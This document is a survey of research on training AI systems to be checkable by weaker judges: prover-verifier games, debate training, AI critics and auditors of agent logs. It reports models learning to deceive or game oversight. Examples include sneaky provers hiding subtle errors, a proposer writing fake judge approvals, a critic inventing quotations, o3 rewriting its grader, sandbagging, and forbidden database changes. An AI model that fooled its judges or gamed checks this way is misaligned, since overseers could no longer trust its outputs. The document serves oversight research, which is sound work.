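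If the prover goes first, any information in its messages helps the verifier reject false claims, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier goes first, the prover has to pass the verifier's test, so the verifier does best with a test that only true claims can pass. The verifier must also choose its test before seeing the question. Otherwise it could adopt the rule "always answer yes" whenever the correct answer was yes.

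In the experiments, verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. Verifiers trained against provers that tried to get a "yes" regardless of the truth learned to use the provers' messages without assuming they were true.

### The helpful prover and the sneaky prover

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to written solutions of grade-school mathematics problems. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier's initial training had used only about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. A single prover model played both a helpful role, in which it had to explain a correct solution, and a sneaky role, in which it was told to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer.

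Each round of training has four steps:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. Half are correct and half are wrong, according to an answer key.
2. They train the verifier, starting again from its original state, to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. They train the prover, also from its original state, on a separate set of problems. It gets the helpful or the sneaky role at random and writes several solutions, which the verifier scores.
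4. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The new solutions go into the verifier's training material for the next round.

A trick that fools one verifier therefore becomes a lesson for the next, and the sneaky prover has to find another.

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for that problem and role. The table shows the reward for a solution that scores 0.5 above the average and for any solution that scores at or below the average.

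| Solution | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.5 above average | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 0.5 above average | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| At or below average, correct or wrong | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover thus loses more for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier than for a wrong one that convinces it moderately well. This departs from the theory, in which a helpful prover always earns more for a correct solution than for a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, but it worked less well. The two roles developed different styles, and the researchers suspect the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors.

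### Accuracy given up for clarity

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, OpenAI, 2024). It became the most accurate prover, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

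Training for checkability raised accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% for checkability and 80% for correctness alone, which would put the starting accuracy at about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax". The tax might be smaller when measured against a correctness-only model that stopped training earlier, while its solutions were still readable, but Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

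To measure legibility, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements of solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, although it solved many more problems. Nobody had trained the prover on human verdicts, so training it against a small verifier had also made its solutions clearer to people.

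Whether this is worth the lost accuracy depends on how well the judge checks and how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the checkable model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones (both rates are invented). Out of 100 problems, the judge accepts 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and leaves 38 problems unsolved. Someone who trusts the less readable model without checking gets 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The checkable model is the better choice if wrong answers do serious harm and unanswered questions do not.

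The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers against it and counted how many steps each needed to find a weakness. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size. When it was a thousandth of the size, two of the three kinds of attack worked until the fifth and last round. A longer or different attack might still succeed.

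The smallest and largest verifiers did badly. The smallest, a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, made training unstable and led to rambling, repetitive solutions. The largest, the same size as the prover, did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these results. Still, the pattern resembles the one for debate, which seemed to help judges in a middle range of ability.

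The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler with training. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In an early round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In a later one, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss that the prover used 5 instead of 3 for Aliya's age.

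People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds, but only in a pilot study with ten participants. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The main study, which is more reliable, showed that people could judge a model trained to help them. It did not include the sneaky prover, so it did not test how well they could resist a model trained to deceive them.

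Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could avoid the loss of accuracy by rewriting the first model's reasoning for a reader. Kim and Lee tested this with small models. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a "translator" to present the solver's answer in a form the verifier could check. Training penalizes the translator for changing the answer, and rewards it for being convincing only when the solver was right. As in the original game, a sneaky translator argues for wrong answers.

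| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it almost completely avoided the tax. But copying an answer preserves its accuracy even if the explanation is useless, so this result does not show that the explanations are useful. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. Their comparison with the original game may also be unfair. The prover in their version of that game could not reason before writing its solution, which they acknowledge could explain much of its poor result.

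A translated solution also might not show how the solver reached its answer. This may not matter in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how someone found it. But if a recommendation depends on the model's motives, a justification written afterwards could hide the real reason for it.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In these games, the verifier decides after reading one message. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let it question the prover over several rounds, as in the formal interactive proofs discussed earlier, but here both are neural networks and the verifier has to learn what to ask. They also showed that Anil and colleagues' guarantee depends on restrictive assumptions about the prover and verifier, and can fail when these are relaxed.

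Hammond and Adam-Day's first task was to decide whether two networks of about ten points have the same pattern of connections. A good verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can answer reliably, the networks probably match. Verifiers that could question a single prover over several rounds learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. Under the one-message rules, the verifier could not choose a point, and interaction did not improve its performance. Two provers did not help either, whether they debated each other or answered separately. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that the matching method is harder to learn with more than one prover.

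In the second task, which was closer to practical use, the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a program met its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half of the programs contained a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Both models trained for eight rounds on earlier exchanges in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Questioning one prover, or two provers that could not communicate, improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone.

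Much of that advantage may have come from how the lone verifier trained. It rejected too many programs at first, and learning only from its own correct verdicts made this worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers during training, its average accuracy rose sharply, while the accuracy of the interactive methods changed little. With every method, the new training also made the verifier less likely to be wrong about the same program in all ten attempts, which was the measure of performance on the hardest cases.

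Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these games partly train a strong model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill could be used to manipulate people. A developer who keeps a sneaky prover to test verifiers therefore has to control access to it.

### Questions without an answer key

Training either kind of prover requires an answer key. Without one, the developer cannot tell which solutions the verifier should accept or whether the sneaky prover's answer is wrong. Using the verifier's verdicts instead would be circular, because every wrong answer that fooled the verifier would be labelled correct in the next round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that agreement between several attempts might replace the key, but a mistake the model makes consistently would pass that test.

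As in the debates about mathematics, an answer key with only final results does not expose faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number, so the verifier can learn to accept such reasoning.

The game can still be useful where a reliable answer key exists, because the trained model will later face new problems of the same kind that nobody has graded. For questions that nobody can grade, developers would have to train on other subjects and hope that the model still writes checkable solutions. Kirchner and colleagues consider this plausible if the training covers many subjects, but they trained on only one dataset, as did Kim and Lee. The human test also doesn't show whether the training would work for questions people cannot grade, because people who struggle with school mathematics in 45 seconds could solve most of it with more time.

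If the training carried over only in part, it could make things worse, because a model might keep the clear, orderly style that the verifier had learned to trust while making kinds of errors that never appeared in training. To detect this, developers would need to test the model on a subject where they know the answers but haven't used them in training. Debate training doesn't need an answer key because a debater's reward can depend only on which side the judge prefers, but this brings back the risk that debaters will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

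## Training debaters against a weak judge

When the judge's verdict sets the reward, a debater can learn to win more often by finding better evidence or better tricks. The first attempts to test which one training produces again used hidden stories. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes one attempt, in which training the debaters did not make the judge significantly more accurate.

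Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported a gain the following year, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which is much more capable, so the debater's only advantage was that it had read the story. They first trained the judge on human verdicts, because standard GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a consultant 72% of the time even though consultants were right only half the time.

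They then trained the debater in four steps:

1. The model learns the format from transcripts of earlier debates by people and by GPT-4.
2. It debates a copy of itself. Each time the side in training has to speak, it writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each one.
3. Each speech gets a score, which is the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed from it.
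4. Training makes the model more likely to produce speeches like the one with the higher score.

None of these steps uses the right answer. During training, the debater's win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 new questions (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 50% of the time, up from 36%, but it did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

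After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant seems to have quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech repeated its first. Debaters that persuaded the judge they had trained against also persuaded GPT-4o, which had taken no part in training. The correlation between their win rates with the two judges was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, so some of what the consultants learned probably worked on only one judge.

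Arnesen and colleagues also separated some of the reasons why debate beats consultancy. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer in separate sessions, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both of those cases side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate come from giving the judge a case for each answer. The other two come from the debaters' replies to each other and their different training. Debates with one turn each, in which neither debater could reply, were as accurate as debates with two. The debaters seem to have learned to present evidence, and there is little sign that refuting the opponent helped the judge.

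In this design the experimenter assigns the answers, so training cannot improve them. But developers want a model that answers correctly without a debate, so more recent experiments let the model propose its own solution and measure how often that solution is right.

### Imitating training by selection

Training runs are expensive, and a disappointing result may come from poor settings rather than a poor debate format. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) avoids both problems by using best-of-*N* selection to imitate training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 responses, at a cost of around $500. After reading each exchange, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was right.

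The researchers imitated a trained critic by giving most weight to the critiques that lowered the judge's rating most. They imitated a trained proposer by favouring the solutions whose ratings stayed highest after criticism. Suppose the judge gives solution X a 90% chance of being right before criticism and 20% after the most damaging critique, while solution Y goes from 80% to 60%. A proposer that faces only the judge would submit X, but one that expects a strong critic would submit Y.

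The experiment covered 28 questions, including programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and mathematical proofs written for the proof checker Lean. Without a critic, selecting for the judge's approval raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points, but on the programming problems accuracy fell while approval rose. Adding a critic counteracted this overfitting to the judge on the programming problems and the proofs.

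The critic had this effect without being optimised. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference on average. A comment under the post suggests that extra critiques help because the judge's ratings can be averaged over them. Averaging over several ordinary critiques gave a large gain, while picking the harshest added little, except on programs when the proposer could also reply.

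In one published example, a critique containing a wrong calculation led the judge to correctly reject a formula. The task was to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a branching network. For a centre with two neighbours, the proposed formula gives 6. One critique miscalculated the true value as 6, concluded that the formula matched by accident, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. Another gave the true value as 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this second critique as a successful counterexample, but the correct value is 5: one step out, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other neighbour.

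Selection can only choose among things the model already writes fairly often, but training can gradually build up behaviour the original model would almost never produce, including a trick that works on every question.

### Training a proposer and a critic together

Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The debaters in DeepMind's 2024 study of nine question sets, also led by Zachary Kenton, had received no training. The judge in the 2026 study was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

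A single model plays both the proposer, Alice, and the critic, Bob:

1. Alice reasons privately and then writes a solution for the others to read.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
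5. The model learns from both sets of rewards.

The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge reads Alice's solution with no critique. To approximate an upper limit, the researchers trained another copy with the answer key. In the other runs, they used the key only to measure the results.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
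| Answer key | 77.3% |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is its gain over the baseline, divided by the gain from having the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

That percentage is much less certain than the order of the three methods. The answer-key figure comes from a single run, and its 95% interval extends down to about 75.9%. If the true value were that low, the two-point gain would be about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent, which makes their statistics overstate the certainty of the results.

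Comparing peak accuracy also favors the baseline, because finding the peak requires an answer key. The baseline's accuracy declined after its peak, while accuracy under debate levelled off and stayed there. A developer who cannot measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy holds steady has an advantage beyond the two-point difference in peak accuracy.

### How the judge's reliability changed

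The baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so the judge must have been approving more wrong answers. To measure this, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The judge accepts *TP* right answers and *FP* wrong ones, and it rejects *FN* right answers and *TN* wrong ones. The figures below are invented and cover 100 solutions, 70 of them right.

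| Invented case | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Alice exploits the judge | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Bob exploits the judge | 7 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

A falling MCC therefore indicates judge hacking by either side. In the DeepMind experiment, MCC fell steadily under the baseline but remained stable for much longer under debate.

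The baseline model had learned to write the verdict itself. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or by Bob, who took no part in this version. By 60%, nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of these solutions is to a problem about a pile of letters. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on the pile in that order, and a secretary types the top one whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. Under that assumption, the order depends only on which of letters 1 to 7 remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the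 afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704.

The solution also included statements that Bob could find no flaws, that the judge found the logic clean, and that the result was an "easy win". The judge repeated the argument and accepted 128.

Alice did not develop this habit under debate, probably because a real critique makes an invented one pointless. She still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable, and the learning rate may be part of the explanation. They cut it to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and a lower rate could delay judge hacking on its own. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they can't show how much the lower rate mattered. A developer could also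 tell the judge to reject any solution in which Alice speaks for somebody else. The two other single-model methods in the paper did not target impersonation. One had the judge compare pairs of solutions and the other had Alice number her steps, and both did worse than the baseline.

### Whether the critic needs training

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tried keeping the critic fixed while Alice learned. The results were no better than the baseline, and they concluded that training the critic is essential. This seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment's result, in which a fixed critic worked as well as an optimised one.

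Another DeepMind experiment suggests a reason for the difference. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The model trained on the judge's approval lost less of its reward on new problems. Mathematical skill is specific to a type of problem, but a sentence announcing that the judge is convinced can go into any solution. Selection on one question at a time cannot reward a trick for working everywhere, a limit that Arcadia Alignment acknowledges in its method. A fixed critic might therefore be good enough under the milder pressure of selection but fail once a long training run finds a trick it doesn't catch. Nobody has yet tested this by applying both selection and training to the same models and questions.

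### Critics that won by length and bluffing

Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In DeepMind's first debate runs, which had no word limits, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think Bob has a natural advantage because he can adapt his attack to a finished solution, while Alice has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

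The researchers therefore set the limits on critiques and reduced Bob's reward when he exceeded them. Under these limits, he had some success pointing out steps that Alice had skipped or not justified. He also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won a majority of votes. In one late debate, Alice calculated a minimum by assuming that a sum could take its lowest conceivable value. Bob explained in under 100 words that no three positive numbers produce that value. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed this and rejected the solution.

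Bob's instructions had no lasting effect on his behaviour. One version told him to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. Early in training he often conceded, but he eventually attacked the same way under both. His reward was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice, whether or not she was right.

A word limit is a crude solution because it can exclude the critiques that a weak judge needs most. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. The limit also does not make honesty the winning strategy. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, Bob mostly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, claimed that she had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters. The judge often believed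 him. A program like the one that checked quotations in the 2024 story debates could catch the invented quotations by comparing them with Alice's full solution.

People could disagree about whether Bob's dishonesty matters. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first response, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They would even let him lie, as long as Alice's solutions become more reliable. But they also want debate to prevent a broader problem, where a model rewarded for cheating becomes willing to cheat in general. The same network plays Alice and Bob, so rewarding Bob for inventing quotations also trains the model that people will later use. The experiments did not measure whether such habits carry over into that model's answers.

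### Teaching a critic to convince the judge of the truth

Bob stopped improving fairly early, so Kenton and colleagues checked whether he lacked the ability. They kept Alice fixed and used the answer key to train Bob under two rewards. He learned to say correctly whether Alice was right reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so, but improved slowly when he was rewarded only if the judge reached the correct verdict.

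The model could therefore tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble passing that knowledge on. The judge may have given too much weight to its first impression, or its votes may have varied too much for Bob to learn what worked. Elasky and colleagues' condition that a judge must be able to use criticism seems to apply to training as well.

The scoring made persuasion harder because the judge rules on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning. Even if Bob exposes a faulty step, the answer may still be right by luck, and the judge has to solve the problem another way to find out. The judge therefore loses part of the advantage of checking only one disputed step.

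### Instructions to mislead

To test whether debate would correct a model that starts out deceptive, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to solve each problem privately and then write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Her accuracy started much lower than without the instruction, but training raised it to about the same peak, and debate again did better than the baseline. At first she sometimes revealed the instruction, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later she ignored it and solved the problems.

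In another run with the weakened judge, both players were told to mislead. Alice still became about as accurate as she was in normal debates with that judge. Bob continued to invent arithmetic errors because the judge kept believing him, so training did not discourage it.

The researchers say the test is mild. An instruction changes how the model behaves at the start without giving it a lasting aim, and here following the instruction reduced Alice's reward, because she could earn more by solving the problem than by hiding an error from Bob. A model with its own aim might also answer correctly throughout training, while correct answers are rewarded, and mislead people afterwards. Its training record would look as good as Alice's.

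Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that two copies of a misaligned model could easily collude. They propose starting debate training while the models are still well enough behaved not to collude. The DeepMind team has left tests on models with learned deceptive behaviour for later work.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

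*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with smaller models. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. In one version the critic spoke once, and in another the proposer replied and the critic then spoke again.

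In both versions, the proposer became more accurate than a model trained on the judge's verdict alone, but less accurate than one trained on the answer key. In the longer version, however, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps because the judge had begun to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate in strong, emotional language. In the longer debates, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

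The proposer could keep improving because training compared its reward on each attempt with its average over eight attempts at the same question. In the last row of the invented table above, the judge accepts only 10% of right answers, but that is still three times its rate for wrong ones. Right answers therefore earn more on average, and the proposer learns to produce more of them. But if each attempt had only a 1% chance of acceptance, the judge would reject all eight 92% of the time, and in those cases the proposer would learn nothing from the comparison.

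Wells and colleagues attribute the problem to two rules: the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, and the critic always speaks last. DeepMind's two-turn debates had both rules, and its standard judge stayed reliable, so these rules alone can't be enough to cause the problem.

Kenton and colleagues point to how easy the questions were. They argue that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, and they think Wells and colleagues limited its responses to 768 tokens (several hundred words) to leave room for improvement. Easy questions leave a critic few real errors to expose. If 90 of 100 solutions are right, a critic that wins only by exposing real errors can win at most 10 debates, and to win more it has to discredit correct work. But harder problems did not protect the judge in DeepMind's runs without word limits, where Bob overwhelmed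 it. And if easy questions are the problem, the pressure to discredit correct work will grow as the proposer improves, whatever questions the developer starts with.

The judge's ability and the length of the critiques seem to explain more of the difference. The critics in Wells and colleagues' experiment could write several times DeepMind's 150-word maximum. When a copy of Qwen3-30B judged the debates instead of Llama, rejections of correct solutions rose more slowly and by less. This stronger judge was almost always right at the start, and the training methods gave similar accuracy with it, so debate had little to add.

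These results come from a single run of each method, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the debate instructions than into the baseline instructions. They regard the improvement as early evidence that debate training can work, not as a comparison of methods. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer shows that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether such changes would make the rules sound or only lead to subtler tricks.

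### When a rebuttal is useful

Giving Alice the last word is another way to limit a bluffing critic. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates without training the debaters, replies made almost no difference to the verdict. The effect of replies varied more in the newer experiments.

| Experiment | What the critic does | Judge | Effect of adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues, no training | May agree with the solution | Weaker model that can reason | Almost none |
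| Arcadia Alignment, selection | Must attack every solution | Weaker model that answers in one word | Better on programs and puzzles, worse on Lean proofs |
| Kenton and colleagues, training | Gains only if the judge rejects the solution | Standard | None |
| Kenton and colleagues, training | Gains only if the judge rejects the solution | Weakened | Better |

DeepMind's weakened judge stayed reliable longest in debates with a rebuttal, then in debates without one, and then in the baseline. Accuracy followed the same order. The model trained against the weakened judge with a rebuttal became nearly as accurate as the one trained against the standard judge without a rebuttal, so the rebuttal made up for much of the reasoning that the researchers had taken away from the judge.

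The difference probably depends on whether the critic makes false claims that the judge cannot check alone. Alice has little to correct when the critic is honest, and a judge that works through the algebra can reject a false claim without her help. But a judge that barely reasons may believe an invented quotation unless Alice points out that she never wrote it. This would also explain why replies added nothing in the debates about hidden stories, where both sides had already presented their cases in the opening round. In a two-turn debate between proposer and critic, by contrast, nobody answers Bob's claims.

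The rebuttals Alice learned to write were not especially honest either. When Bob wrote in capital letters, she did too, and she accused him of bad faith. On the Lean proofs in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, rebuttals won the judge's approval more often while accuracy fell, so having the last word mostly helped the proposer defend wrong proofs.

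## Evidence from code review, research audits and an incident investigation

The training experiments scored every answer against an answer key. Someone who reviews a program, audits a research project or investigates an incident usually has no key, and the material is much longer than a competition problem. AI systems already help with all three jobs. In most cases a model criticises the work and a person decides, which is a proposer-critic debate without the proposer's reply. Elasky and colleagues found that on programming problems nearly all of the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening statement, so the missing reply may not matter much.

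### Criticism of summaries and programs

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to point out flaws in short summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Reviewers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms by the model, which they could copy or edit. Those who saw the criticisms listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

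Reviewers may copy criticisms that are wrong, so a longer list is not necessarily better. The researchers therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. The writers recorded the flaw and later checked the reviewers' lists.

| Misleading summaries | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with model |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
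| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, so the reviewers were not copying whatever the model wrote. But these figures imply that invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, reviewers missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could often detect that a summary was flawed but not write a useful criticism of it, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. Four years later, DeepMind's trained critic could similarly recognise wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge.

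OpenAI then moved from summaries to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, on people's ratings of its criticisms. To obtain known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. In one published example, a program is supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it just checks whether the file's path starts with that name. CriticGPT flagged that a path in a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2", would also pass.

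CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The contractors often wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the libraries involved, so the best human reviewers might have done better.

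The model also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. It is hard to separate this from its success at finding real bugs, because a critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by changing how strongly their selection method favoured longer criticisms, but they didn't know which balance was best for training.

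Some contractors wrote their reviews by editing CriticGPT's criticism. These reviews were much more thorough than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own. The contractors mainly helped by filtering out false alarms. They often deleted the model's comments and seldom added new ones, so their reviews were about as thorough as the model's.

Both test sets contained only programs with known bugs, and the raters read a description of the bug before comparing criticisms. The experiment therefore shows that a critic can help people find real errors, but it didn't measure how often a reviewer with a critic would reject a correct program.

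In a separate test closer to ordinary use, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these answers involved no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and could see the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who worked without criticisms rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

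The description suggests that the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. The comparison would then overstate the benefit. If CriticGPT had flagged half of the answers, for example, only 12% of all the answers would have a confirmed problem. Nobody knew the true quality of these answers either, so a persuasive but mistaken criticism would count as a success. Still, the test shows that people were missing problems they accepted once a model pointed them out.

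### False alarms in agents' logs

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code. Many AI systems now work as agents, taking long series of actions such as editing files and running programs, and reviewers have to read the logs. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested five models as auditors on logs that people had already labelled for misbehaviour. They set the threshold so that 5% of harmless logs would raise an alarm. At that threshold, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

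Some of the cheating was easy to recognise. In one log, OpenAI's o3 changed the function that graded its program so that every submission would get full marks, and described the effect in its reasoning. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then deleted those instructions from its reasoning. Detection rates could differ for misbehaviour that arises without instructions.

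Even an auditor with a good detection rate raises mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 logs contain sandbagging. An auditor with the rates above would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 495 harmless logs, so only 14% of its alarms would be real. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are unsuitable when someone has to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

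The second use also depends on knowing the error rates precisely. In the invented example, the auditor flags 5.75% of all logs. With a false-positive rate of 5%, this implies that 1% of the logs contain sandbagging. If the false-positive rate on these logs were actually 4%, the same number of alarms would imply 2.3%. An auditor tested on one kind of work could therefore give a badly wrong estimate on another.

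Repeating an audit doesn't reveal this sort of error. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and had a language model judge from each transcript whether the agent had done its job. When the judge assessed a transcript again, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed only 56.2% of the time with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one. In 11 episodes where the agent made a forbidden change to the database, the judge approved at least 10, and a stronger judge approved 6. A simple program that checked for forbidden changes caught all 11.

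The program works only when someone can specify in advance whether a change should occur. In those cases, it serves the same purpose as the quotation checker in the story debates.

### Looking for sabotaged research

No simple program can tell whether a research project has reached an honest conclusion. If developers use AI systems for safety research, a misaligned system could make small changes that slow the work or make a dangerous model look safe. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built Auditing Sabotage Bench to test whether auditors can catch such changes. It contains nine machine-learning research projects, each with an honest version and versions altered to mislead. Neither frontier models nor people with AI assistance caught the sabotage reliably.

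Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) tried debate on this benchmark in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, a research note from November. Debate gave little or no improvement over a single model acting as judge. They had more success with many agents working in parallel, each investigating one specific way the project might have gone wrong.

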